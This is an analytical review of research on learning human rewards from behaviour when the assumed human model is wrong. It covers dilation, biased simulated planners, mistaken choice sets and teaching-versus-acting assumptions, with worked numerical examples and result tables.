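In *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment*, Callahan and Catanach (2026) find this pattern in Bayesian experimental design, which chooses experiments by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty. When the model or the method of inference is wrong, the designs ranked most informative can amplify bias and produce confident, incorrect conclusions. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) introduced the Expected Generalized Information Gain for this situation. It measures the information gained or lost, relative to a true model, when the experimenter uses a flawed one. Callahan and Catanach show that this measure also violates Blackwell's ordering.

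Callahan and Catanach respond by changing the axioms to allow for misspecification. They prove that the 2023 measure satisfies the new axioms as a criterion that penalises errors of inference, and derive a second measure that penalises errors in the model instead. Giving up Blackwell's ordering seems right here, since a measure that always ranked thirteen trips above twelve would misdescribe what the overconfident learner gets from them. But a measure defined relative to the truth is hard to use in practice, because it requires a stand-in for the truth, and a designer who had a reliable one could give it to the learner.

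### Knowing the prior but not the link

The overconfident learner has a definite but mistaken view of how trips relate to rewards. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) considers an agent with no view at all. In their example, a doctor has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but she doesn't know which. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern argue that this is often sensible.

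For a learner, the disease becomes the reward parameter θ and the address becomes the behaviour b. The learner knows the true distribution of θ but nothing about how behaviour depends on it. It therefore considers a whole set 𝒫 of joint distributions, containing every one that agrees with the prior. Each member of the set amounts to a different human model. Let L be the loss, let a* be the best action under the prior, and let δ be any rule for choosing actions from behaviour, including rules that randomise. Grünwald and Halpern's Proposition 2.1 is

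$$\mathbb{E}_{P(\theta)}\left[L(\theta, a^*)\right] = \inf_{\delta}\, \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\, \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[L(\theta, \delta(b))\right]$$

Falling back to the prior, which means choosing a*, gives the lowest worst-case expected loss of any rule. In one member of the set, behaviour is independent of reward, so no rule can have a lower expected loss than a* there. The expected loss of a* is the same under every member because its loss depends only on θ, so no rule can have a lower worst case.

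Suppose that one third of drivers value quiet and that a wrong recommendation carries a loss of 1. A learner that ignores trips and always recommends the motorway has an expected loss of 1/3, whatever the true link between preference and route. A second learner updates every distribution in the set. After a back-road trip, the set includes a distribution in which only drivers who value quiet take the back road, and another in which only drivers who don't care about quiet take it. The probability that this driver values quiet was exactly 1/3, and now it could be anything from 0 to 1. A motorway trip has the same effect. Statisticians call this spreading dilation. If the second learner then guards against the worst case, it tosses a coin between the two roads, and its expected loss is 1/2.

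Robust experimental design has the same limit. According to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026), if a worst-case analysis allows every possible truth, the worst-case information gain is zero, because one of those truths makes the data independent of the parameter. The paper's method limits how far the truth may be from the assumed model.

Ignoring the trip has another advantage, which Grünwald and Halpern call reliability. A learner that ignores it gets the loss it expects, as long as its prior is right. The overconfident learner expects to be wrong 10% of the time but is wrong 40% of the time.

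The proposition also requires that the loss does not depend on the observed behaviour. Grünwald and Halpern give a case where the loss from a mistake doubles if the observation and the target differ. With an even prior, a learner that ignores the observation has a worst-case loss of 1. A rule that follows the observation one third of the time and predicts the opposite two thirds of the time has a loss of 2/3 in every case.

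### Paying not to know

A person whose beliefs dilate might pay to avoid evidence. Bradley and Steele describe two urns of ten balls each, with ten black and ten white balls split between them in unknown proportions. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a ball from it. You can take a bet that wins 3 if the ball is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before you learn which urn was selected, the probability of black is one half and the bet is worth 1. Once you know the urn, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. If you judge options by their worst case, you will then decline the bet and get nothing. Foreseeing this, you would pay up to 1 not to learn which urn was selected.

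The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, who had noticed something similar in 2004, saw it as a flaw in choosing the action with the best worst case after each observation, and as a problem for worst-case reasoning generally. Grünwald and Halpern agree about choosing after each observation, but they defend choosing a whole rule in advance by its worst case, which in their basic setting means ignoring the evidence. In a 2008 passage that Neth quotes, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld argued that the only theory of rational choice they knew of that never allows paying to avoid free data is Bayesian decision theory with a single well-behaved prior. Neth replies that even this theory can allow it once people doubt their own updating.

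Bradley and Steele want to keep imprecise beliefs without having to pay to avoid information. They argue that a sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence and keep the money. They favour a permissive rule that allows any option unless some alternative is better under every distribution in the set representing the person's beliefs. They prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes permits it.

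Much of this dispute is about people who can't stop evidence from changing their beliefs. But a designer can decide before deployment that the learner will not update on trips, so the learner has no reason to give anything up to avoid seeing them. The remaining question is whether the designer should judge that decision by its worst case.

### How much knowledge of the link is enough

Few designers are as ignorant as Proposition 2.1 assumes. At the other extreme, if the set contains a single joint distribution, the learner should condition on the information. Grünwald and Halpern find that between these extremes, what the learner should do depends on which distributions the set contains.

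The reasoning behind the proposition also applies to some smaller sets. Ignoring the trip still has the best worst case as long as the set includes one link too weak to change the best action. So it isn't enough to know that drivers who value quiet take the back road at least as often as other drivers, because they might take it equally often. With the 80% prior, knowing that drivers are at least 60% reliable isn't enough either, but if the designer knows they are at least 85% reliable, a learner that follows the trip has the better worst case.

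A designer might instead put a flat prior over all the possible links and update it on data. Grünwald and Halpern test this in a case where the observation is unrelated to the target. Applied to drivers, half of them value quiet, wrongly recommending the back road gives a loss of 1.4, and wrongly recommending the motorway gives a loss of 1. The learner has seen four earlier drivers' trips and knows what those four wanted. Because of chance patterns in this data, it recommends the back road to the next driver about 35% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.57, which is 14% more than the 0.50 it would have had by ignoring trips. This is partly because the flat prior gives zero probability to trips and rewards being exactly independent. Grünwald and Halpern suggest giving that possibility a probability of one half.

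They also report that if trips reveal the reward perfectly, the same learner makes no mistakes after four drivers, while a learner that ignores trips still loses 0.50. Compared with ignoring trips, the flat prior increases loss by 0.07 when trips are useless and reduces it by 0.50 when they are perfect. Ignoring trips therefore gives the lower worst-case loss. Grünwald and Halpern acknowledge that using trips can be better on worst-case *regret*, which is measured against the best rule for the true link.

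The two standards lead to different choices even for a single trip. Suppose one third of drivers value quiet, and the designer knows only that drivers are between 50% and 100% reliable. Always recommending the motorway has the lowest worst-case loss, 1/3. Its regret relative to a learner that knows the true reliability can also reach 1/3, because following a perfectly reliable driver's trip would have avoided every mistake. Always following the trip has a regret of at most 1/6. The lowest worst-case regret, 1/9, comes from following the trip two thirds of the time and recommending the motorway otherwise.

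## Simulated people with known biases

In the driver examples, the human model was wrong about only one number, the driver's reliability. Chan and colleagues tested whether documented psychological biases that affect long sequences of decisions can also make a learner do worse than its prior. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality and ran exact Bayesian inference on their behaviour. They compared a learner whose model included the bias with one that used the usual Boltzmann model.

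### Why simulate people

An experimenter can't choose which bias a volunteer has. Real people have several at once, including some that nobody has described yet. Scoring is a harder problem, because log loss requires the person's true θ. If volunteers write down what they want before they act, and a bias affects both what they write and what they do, the experimenter may mark a wrong inference as correct without ever finding out.

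One way round this is to tell people what to aim for. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game where the player must land on a pad. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a learner on behaviour from tasks with known rewards. This works if people behave the same way once the learner is in use, but they may make different mistakes when they pursue a goal of their own.

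The experimenter sets θ in a simulation, so the score is exact. The drawback is that each simulated person has only one bias, in the form the experimenter chose.

### Eight changes to the Bellman update

A rational planner needs to know how good each situation is, counting everything that could follow from it. The Bellman update computes this in rounds. Every state starts with a value of zero. In each round, a state's new value is the best total the person can get by taking one step and then collecting the current value of the state it leads to. After enough rounds the values stop changing, and the planner takes the action with the highest total:

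$$V_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r_\theta(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\,\big]$$

Here, s is the current state, a is an action, s′ is a possible next state, and V_i is the value after i rounds. The discount rate γ sets how much the next state's value counts now.

As a two-step example, take two commuters who want the same thing and differ only in γ. The motorway takes two minutes in the slip-road queue and then 18 minutes of driving. The back road adds no time at the first step and 25 minutes at the second. With γ = 0.99, the discounted totals are −19.8 for the motorway and −24.8 for the back road, so the driver takes the motorway. With γ = 0.2, the totals are −5.6 and −5.0, so the short-sighted driver takes the back road.

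Each simulated bias changes one part of this calculation:

| Bias | Part changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | The maximum over actions | Mixes in worse actions; β sets how rarely |
| Illusion of control | The probabilities | Raises each to the power n; a large n treats the likeliest outcome as certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | The probabilities | Inflates good outcomes if ω is positive, bad ones if it is negative |
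| Prospect bias | The reward | Compresses large gains and losses; c sets how much losses weigh |
| Extremal bias | The sum of present and future | Follows the most intense moment instead of the total, as α nears 1 |
| Myopic discount | The discount rate | Lowers γ |
| Myopic value iteration | The number of rounds | Stops after h steps and ignores everything later |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The discounting formula | Favours rewards now over later ones; k sets how strongly |

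If a level crossing is open half the time and causes a ten-minute delay when closed, an optimist with a strength setting of ω = 0.2 per minute plans as if it were open 88% of the time.

### The Boltzmann learner against the prior

The main experiment used 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of two next states, with random probabilities. Three of the states gave a reward when the person left them, and each reward could take four values, so there were 64 possible θ. The learner watched the person for 3, 15 or 30 steps. Because it applied Bayes' rule exactly, any error came from the human model and not from an approximation.

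A learner that ignores the behaviour keeps its prior, which gives each of the 64 rewards the same probability, so its log loss is ln 64, or about 4.16 nats. The experimenters drew the true rewards from this prior, so it is accurate, even though it favours no reward over another.

Chan and colleagues then gave the learner a Boltzmann model with β = 10, whatever bias the person really had. In some cases, inference was so poor that the learner would have done better to keep its prior, though they did not show this for every bias at every strength. The damage from the wrong model was also far larger than the differences between biases when the learner had the right one, so knowing the bias mattered much more than which bias the person had.

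The choice of β = 10 helps explain the result. If an action is worth one unit less in the long run than the alternative, a Boltzmann person with β = 10 takes it about once in 22,000 times, but a biased person may take it regularly. Two such steps in a 30-step record together have a probability of about 1 in 500 million under the true reward, so almost any θ that makes them look sensible will fit the record better than the true reward does. Long-run values add up rewards over many steps, so small differences in reward can produce a one-unit gap.

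The model the learner assumed, Boltzmann choice with β = 10, was also among the three planners that revealed the most about the reward after 30 steps when the learner knew each bias exactly. A learner that assumes this model by default therefore draws some of the strongest conclusions that any of these models would justify, even though the people it observes may not fit the model at all.

### A short-sighted walker

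Chan and colleagues illustrate the failure in a five-by-five gridworld of ice with holes and two reward cells. The walker moves in the direction she intends 80% of the time and slips sideways otherwise. Falling into a hole gives a reward of −10. Each reward cell is worth a whole number from 0 to 4, which makes 25 possible combinations, so a uniform prior has a log loss of ln 25, or 3.22 nats.

The walker plans at most four steps ahead, which is far enough to reach the reward cell at the bottom of the grid but not the one at the top. The top cell has no effect on her plan, so she walks to the bottom even if the top cell is worth 4 and the bottom cell only 1. A learner with a Boltzmann model assumes that she considered both cells and would have gone to the top if it were worth much more. It concludes that the bottom cell is worth nearly as much as the top one, or more, and gives the true values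 of 4 and 1 almost no probability.

A stripped-down version shows how much this costs. Treat the walk as one choice between two cells, each worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and ignore the distance, the slipping and the holes. The walker goes to the bottom cell whenever it is worth anything, which is true of 20 of the 25 combinations. The average log loss over those 20 is:

| Learner | Log loss after the walk |
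|---|---|
| Falls back to the prior | 3.22 |
| Knows that she sees only the bottom cell | 3.00 |
| Boltzmann model, β = 1 | 3.31 |
| Boltzmann model, β = 10 | 7.66 |

The β = 10 learner does at least as well as the prior in 14 of the 20 combinations. Its beliefs improve on the prior in the 10 where the bottom cell is better, and match it exactly in the 4 where the cells are equal. In the other 6, where the top cell is better, it loses between 12.5 and 32.5 nats each time, and these losses outweigh the gains. Reading the walk correctly gains just 0.22 nats, because the walk shows only that the bottom cell is worth something.

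Whether these beliefs reduce the learner's reward depends on the decision. If it has to choose a cell, it goes to the bottom, as the correctly informed learner does. The bottom cell is worth 2.5 on average in these cases and the top cell 2. But suppose the bottom cell becomes unreachable, and the learner has to decide whether to give up 1.5 in reward to reach the top. The prior puts the top cell at 2 on average, and the walk gives no information about it, so going gains 0.5 on average. The β = 10 learner has lowered its estimate to 1.2, so it stays where it is and earns nothing. In this decision it does worse than the prior in reward as well as in log loss.

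### What a biased person can reveal

Most of Chan and colleagues' paper is about the opposite case, in which the learner knows the bias. In the random problems, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner, given enough steps, inferred the reward better than it could from a rational person. The researchers had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Optimism with ω = 3.16 was best after 30 steps, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The statistical test compared the rational planner with the best strength of each bias, so it shows that some amount of bias can help, but not that the amount found in real people does.

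The gridworld shows why. A hole lies near the direct route to the larger reward. A rational walker goes around it and heads for the larger reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0, so a learner cannot infer the smaller reward's value from her path. A walker who plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth 1. Her mistake depends on θ, so a learner can use it to infer something about θ.

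The merging driver described earlier comes from the paper's driving task, which works the same way. She wants to fit between two slower cars while keeping up her speed, and her four possible rewards differ only in how much she cares about speed. She plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step, then plans again. The learner knows how far ahead she plans.

| Measure | Plans 3 steps ahead | Plans 5 steps ahead | Plans 7 steps ahead |
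|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained (nats) | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of best-fit reward to the true one | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Return from best-fit reward | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

The seven-step driver always merges between the two cars, so the learner's log loss stays at the prior's value of ln 4, or 1.386. The more short-sighted drivers merge there only if they care little about speed, and otherwise overtake by leaving the road. The information figures closely match this behaviour. Sorting four equally likely rewards into two groups of two gives 0.693 nats, and separating one reward from the other three gives 0.562.

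The last two rows come from a different method, which finds a single best-fit reward. Chan and colleagues scaled the return so that perfect driving scores 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0. With the seven-step driver, the best-fit reward hardly resembles the true one (a similarity of 1 would mean they point in the same direction), yet a car that optimises it still gets 86% of the possible return. The five-step driver leads to a slightly better return than the three-step driver, although the inferred reward is less accurate. The experimenters started the search at the true reward to keep it from getting stuck, which favours the method.

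Chan and colleagues also prove that the advantage over rational behaviour can be as large as the prior's uncertainty allows. Suppose the back road is better than the motorway for every driver, by 1, 2, 3 or 4 units. A rational driver always takes the back road, so watching her can't show which of the four values is correct. A Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, depending on the value, so an observer who knows the frequency can work out the value. The same argument works for any number of values.

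The proof assumes that the learner sees the driver's whole policy, meaning the exact probability of each choice. Real learners see only a limited number of choices. In this example, a single trip provides about 0.05 of the 1.39 nats that the full policy would provide, and distinguishing a probability of 95% from one of 98% takes many trips.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows a similar contrast for people who are still getting better at a task. If the learner knows only that the person's average regret, measured against the best fixed action, shrinks towards zero, it can work out which action is best. But no method can guarantee accurate estimates of how good the other actions are, however long the learner watches. If the person instead chooses Boltzmann-rationally, and her estimates of the rewards approach the truth, the learner can recover the rewards from how often she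 takes each action, provided it knows the sum of the rewards.

The extra information is useful only if the situation changes. A learner that has to recommend a route on the same roads already knows that the back road is better. Chan and colleagues construct a case in which the consequences of each action change and the new best action depends on θ. A learner that watched a rational person must rely on its prior alone, while one that knows the Boltzmann person's policy can find the best action every time.

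They suggest that people could be trained to demonstrate tasks in a biased way, for instance short-sightedly, so that robots learn more from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests a related idea, bringing people's judgements closer to the model the learner already uses. One such model assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by the total reward in each, and another by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. If this works, a designer could reduce misspecification without changing the learner.

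### The right bias at the wrong strength

A designer will rarely know a person's exact discount rate. Chan and colleagues therefore had the learner assume the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases, it still inferred the reward much better than the Boltzmann learner did. It also beat the Boltzmann learner when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, either a low discount rate when the person really stopped planning after h steps, or the reverse.

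The walker example shows how this can happen. A learner that thinks she plans three steps ahead, when she really plans four, still correctly assumes that she doesn't consider the top cell. As long as the bottom cell is within three steps, this learner draws the same conclusion as one with the correct model. Getting the strength of a bias wrong does harm only when it changes which rewards the person seems to have considered.

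This is encouraging, but the comparison is with the Boltzmann learner, which is easy to beat when it does worse than the prior. A designer deciding whether to use the behaviour at all needs to compare the log loss with 4.16 nats. Chan and colleagues add that a learner still needs a precise model to get the extra information that biased behaviour can carry.

A learner can also work with a bias whose strength is known but whose type is not. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes only an upper limit on how far each of several demonstrators falls short of the best possible behaviour. The learner rules out every reward under which any demonstrator would exceed their limit, and keeps the rest. A short-sighted person and an optimist can both fit within such a limit, so the learner doesn't need to know which is which. But if a demonstrator is worse than their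 limit allows, the learner can reject the true reward.

### From small simulations to other settings

The evidence that a wrong model can be worse than the prior comes mostly from problems with ten states. Inference is scored by log loss, so a few confident errors can outweigh many good inferences. Chan and colleagues also found that the wrong model greatly harmed inference in the driving task, but they say more realistic tests are needed. They describe their work as an analysis, not a practical algorithm, and it gives no rule a designer could use to tell from observed behaviour whether the human model is bad enough to abandon.

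*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, reused several of the biased Bellman updates in gridworlds but measured reward instead of beliefs. It scored each learner by its regret relative to a policy that is optimal for the true reward. One learner assumed β = 1, another estimated β from behaviour under known rewards, and a third was given the exact bias. Estimating β lowered regret for people who were short-sighted or had extremal bias, but not for optimists. The first two learners, both Boltzmann, often did much worse than the third. A wrong model can therefore reduce reward as well as increase log loss, but the experiment had no learner that kept its prior, so it can't show whether learning from behaviour with a wrong model is ever worse than ignoring the behaviour.

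Ghosal and colleagues investigated why optimists were different. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β was much the same whatever their reward, so an estimate from one task carried over to another. For optimists, it varied more between rewards. When the optimism was very strong, no reward made the behaviour look Boltzmann-rational, and all the rewards fitted about equally badly.

The closest thing to a larger-scale replication is a language-model study, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026). It used about 29,000 test cases designed to trigger cognitive biases such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first piece of information they see. Each case had a correct answer and a biased one, and the simulated judges preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Horter and colleagues fitted a reward model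 to these judgements with a fixed β, then trained a language model to score well on it.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Fixed β, judges prefer the biased answer half the time | 47.9% |
| Fixed β, judges prefer the biased answer three times in four | 1.8% |
| β lowered for judgements that look biased, same judges | 67.6% |

The untrained model corresponds to a learner that has fallen back on its prior, and it does far better than the model trained on mostly biased judges. Lowering the fixed β didn't help. Values from 0.1 to 1 all led to roughly the same collapse, because a fixed β changes how strongly the reward model responds to the judgements but not which answer the judgements support. These judges are right 25% of the time, so more of their judgements only make the learner surer of the wrong answer, as with the driver whose trips suit her less than half the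 time.

The method in the last row depends on a second language model that estimates how likely each judgement is to reflect a bias. For the types of bias that this model could barely detect, the improvement over a fixed β was one percentage point or less. The judges were simulated, like the people in Chan and colleagues' experiments, and the experimenters chose how often the judges were wrong. A designer working with real judges would have to find out how often they are wrong before she could tell which row of the table applies.

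## Which errors mislead and which do not

An error in the human model can make the learner too confident in the right direction, not confident enough in it, or wrong about the direction. In the earlier example, half of all drivers value quiet and 60% of trips suit the driver. After one back-road trip, the correct probability that the driver values quiet is 0.60, and the prior's log loss is 0.69.

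| Learner's probability after the trip | Error | Log loss after one trip | After many independent trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | None | 0.67 | Settles on the true reward |
| 0.55 | Too timid | 0.68 | Settles on the true reward, more slowly |
| 0.90 | Overconfident | 0.98 | Settles on the true reward |
| 0.40 | Reversed | 0.75 | Settles on the wrong reward |

After one trip, the reversed learner has better beliefs than the overconfident one because its beliefs are still close to its prior. With more trips, the overconfident learner corrects its beliefs while the reversed learner becomes badly wrong, so the direction of the error matters most when there is a lot of behaviour to learn from.

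The last column assumes that drivers' mistakes are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) distinguishes independent from correlated errors among people who compare answers from language models. Temporary changes in the raters' state average out like noise if they shift judgements independently around a stable preference, but averaging helps less if the shifts are correlated across raters.

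### Options the person never had

A wrong assumption about which options someone considered can cause any of these errors. Suppose half of shoppers like flashy wrapping, half want more peanuts, and none notices the cheaper packet. They all buy the expensive packet with flashy wrapping, so the purchase carries no information about their preferences and the correct posterior is the prior. A learner that assumes shoppers compared both packets and chose the one they preferred 90% of the time gives "likes flashy wrapping" a probability of 0.9. Its average log loss is 1.20, against 0.69 for the prior, and the loss rises with every further purchase.

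Freedman and colleagues sort such mistakes by two features. The first is whether the learner's assumed set of options leaves out some of the person's real options, adds extra ones, or both. The second is whether the person had the best option, meaning the one in either set that scores highest under her true reward. They label each class with a letter and a number, using A when the person had the best option and B when only the learner's set contains it.

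Class B1 doesn't exist, because a set with no extra options can't contain one the person lacked. The classes also leave out cases where only the person had the best option. She would choose it, and seeing a choice it had assumed was impossible would alert the learner to its error.

The experimenters tested the five classes in four gridworlds of 20 by 20 squares. The robot starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the bottom right, and each square contains an amount of lava between 0 and 1. The reward for a path is the sum of a fixed bonus of 2 for reaching the goal, the lava crossed times one weight, and the number of steps times another. The learner knows the bonus but not the two weights, and starts with a uniform prior over them. For each class and gridworld, the experimenters drew six random pairs of choice sets from the paths that would be optimal under some reward. The simulated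 person demonstrated the best path in her set, and the learner updated its prior with the Boltzmann formula, using its own set.

Regret here is the return lost compared with a learner that saw the same demonstration and assumed the right options.

| Class | Learner's set compared with the person's | Person had the best option | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Options missing | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
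| A2 | Extra options | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Extra options, including the best | No | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | Some missing, some extra, including the best | No | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set usually didn't change what the robot did. The high mean for B3 comes from a few runs with very high regret. The worst run had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the class's mean, and without it the mean would be about 1.1. With only 24 runs per class, the exact figures are uncertain, but 24.7 is far above the highest regret in A3 or B2, which was 1.6.

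The peanut shopper belongs to B2. So does a person in a fifth gridworld, where Freedman and colleagues replaced the random sets with a plausible bias. She took the word "goal" to mean the place where the path must end, so she never considered a path that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. The learner assumed she had rejected it. Its regret was 0.67, and its beliefs were more spread out than those of the correctly informed learner. A learner can therefore be uncertain and still favour the wrong rewards, so measuring its confidence would not reveal the problem.

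### How a learner comes to believe the opposite

Dividing the Boltzmann formula through by its numerator shows what happens in the worst B3 cases:

$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c' \neq c} e^{\beta\,[r_\theta(c') - r_\theta(c)]}}$$

The sum runs over the options the learner assumes the person turned down. If every one of them is better than her choice under her true reward, each term is above 1. With n options, the true reward then gives her choice a probability below 1/n, the probability of picking it at random. Reversing the sign of every weight in the reward brings each term below 1 and raises the probability of her choice above 1/n. The learner therefore shifts belief from the true reward to its opposite, whatever positive β it assumes.

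In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the person can show only two paths, both bad, and she picks the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumes she chose from a set that leaves out the path she rejected and includes shorter paths with less lava, which she couldn't show. The path she showed is the longest in that set and has the most lava, so the learner infers that she likes lava and long walks.

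This can't happen in the A classes. The person's choice is the best option in both her set and the learner's, so every option the learner thinks she rejected really is worse, and the true reward becomes more probable relative to its opposite. B2 offers partial protection because the learner's set includes every option she had. If she had at least two, some of the comparisons the learner assumes are ones she actually made. The peanut shopper had only one option, so this protection doesn't apply in her case.

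### When the mistakes cancel out

A1 and A2 have exactly opposite mean regrets, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must. Suppose a person would choose the same thing from either of two choice sets. If she has the first set and the learner assumes the second, the regret is the return from reasoning with the first set minus the return from reasoning with the second. Swapping the sets doesn't change the observed choice, so it only reverses the sign of the regret. If both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is zero.

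Assuming the wrong choice set can work better than assuming the right one, because the extra comparisons may be true. Suppose a driver takes the motorway without considering a mountain pass that she would have rejected. A learner that wrongly assumes she considered the pass still correctly infers that she prefers the motorway to it.

The theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The person must make the same choice from both sets, which rules out the peanut shopper, who would have bought the cheap packet if she had wanted more peanuts and seen it. The designer must also be as likely to assume too many options as too few, but inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that a person could have demonstrated anything physically possible, which is nearly always too many. Even where the conditions hold, the zero is an average over runs that differ widely.

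### Would the prior have done better?

Freedman and colleagues' regret doesn't answer this, because their benchmark is a learner with the right choice set. Write R for the return, under the true reward, of a learner that uses the right set, the wrong set or only the prior:

$$R_{\text{prior}} - R_{\text{wrong}} = \left(R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{wrong}}\right) - \left(R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{prior}}\right)$$

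The experimenters report the first bracket, which is the regret, but not the second, which is what a correctly informed learner gains from the demonstration. With a B2 regret of 0.228, the prior beats the wrong model exactly when that gain is less than 0.228. Running a third robot on the prior's mean reward in the same gridworlds would show which does better. To compare log loss, the experimenters would need the probability each learner gave to the true weights, since entropy measures only how spread out the beliefs are. Chan and colleagues made this kind of comparison for psychological biases.

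In the worst B3 runs, the prior would probably have done better than the wrong model of human behaviour. Positive and negative weights on lava are equally likely under the prior, so a robot acting on it would mostly head for the goal. It might cross some lava on the way, but it would have no reason to seek lava out.

### A large set or a small one

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the learner a large choice set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. In their example, someone steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry coffee upright, but even their best attempt spills most of the coffee. A learner that assumes they could have shown any motion concludes that they wanted to spill it.

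Suppose a person always picks the best option available, and a learner knows this but may be wrong about which options the person had. If the learner includes options the person didn't have, the worst case is that it becomes certain of the wrong reward. If it leaves out options the person did have, the worst case is that it considers only the option the person chose. Every reward explains that choice equally well, so the posterior equals the prior.

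Their assumptions support the stronger conclusion that a set of options that is too small can make the demonstration uninformative, but can't lower the true reward's probability below its prior. A choice that is best among all the options the person had is also best among any smaller set that includes it, so the true reward explains the choice at least as well as any other reward does. This guarantee no longer holds if the person sometimes picks a worse option by mistake.

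The two papers also disagree about confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that assuming the person had too many options makes the learner overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues measured overconfidence when options were missing. The difference may come from the noise in the learner's model. If the learner assumes a perfect chooser, an extra option can only rule rewards out, but under a Boltzmann model it can also make rewards harder to tell apart. Suppose a choice gives one of two rewards a probability of 66%, and the learner then adds an option that is nearly as good as the chosen one under that reward and much worse under the other. Under the favoured reward, the person would often have picked the new option, so that reward's probability can fall to 51%.

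The papers' advice is easier to reconcile, because the damage in both comes from a better option that the learner counts but the person lacked. Enlarging the learner's set of options is safe when the person really had the best one, as in A2, but it misleads the learner in the coffee example. Shrinking the set is safe if the person had the options that remain, but in B3 the small set contains the wrong ones. So a designer should include an option only if there is good reason to think the person knew about it and could have taken it. Leaving out a real option did little damage in Freedman and colleagues' runs, 0.04 on average.

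Waiting for people to reveal their options by using them doesn't work well. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a person with two options and a β of 5 has at most a 29% chance of showing the worse one at least once in 50 demonstrations. They generate alternatives from each demonstration by adding small disturbances or making the joystick inputs fewer or steadier. In their study, ten students taught a robot arm three tasks that the controls prevented them from demonstrating properly. The learner using these alternatives estimated the rewards more accurately than one that assumed the person could give any demonstration. It also had lower regret, measured against the best motion for the true reward. The study did not include a learner that kept its prior.

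Confusing an overlooked option with an unattractive one is sometimes harmless. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) describes how ignoring what people encountered confuses exposure with taste. But *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) proves that an economist who knows how demand responds to prices and income can work out how much price changes hurt consumers without telling the two apart. For example, a rise in the price of the cheap peanuts affects neither a shopper who dislikes them nor one who never saw them. The proof requires that price changes don't alter which products people consider. This condition fails when the learner does the shopping itself, because it can see both packets.

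### Teachers and people who merely act

People who know a robot is watching may act to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse for the robot to assume someone is teaching when they aren't, or to miss that they are. In their example, a robot watches someone walk and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a teacher walks on the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If it isn't, both keep to the pavement.

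A learner that expects a teacher draws a strong conclusion from a walk on the pavement, since a teacher would have used the grass if she could. If teachers take permitted grass 99% of the time, and grass is permitted in half of all places, the average log losses are:

| Learner | Person merely acts | Person teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Expects someone who merely acts | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Expects a teacher | 1.16 | 0.03 |
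| Falls back to the prior | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Overlooking a teacher makes the learner timid. Imagining one makes it overconfident, and only then does it do worse than the prior.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations of person and learner always rank in this order when the two share a payoff. The proof has three steps. If the person teaches, the learner that expects teaching does best, because it is the best response to her. If the learner expects her to act without teaching, a teacher still does at least as well as a non-teacher, because she adapts to that learner. If the person doesn't teach, the learner that expects no teaching does best, again because it is the best response.

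The prior also fits into this ranking if the payoff depends only on what the learner concludes or does. The learner can always ignore the behaviour, so its best response to a non-teacher does at least as well as the prior. Only one of the four combinations can therefore do worse than the prior, the one in which the learner mistakes a non-teacher for a teacher.

Data from real people complicate this. Milli and Dragan reused an experiment in which 60 people recruited online moved through gridworlds with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or deducted two points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants scored only for their own moves. The experimenters told the others that a second person would see their path and use it in another grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own.

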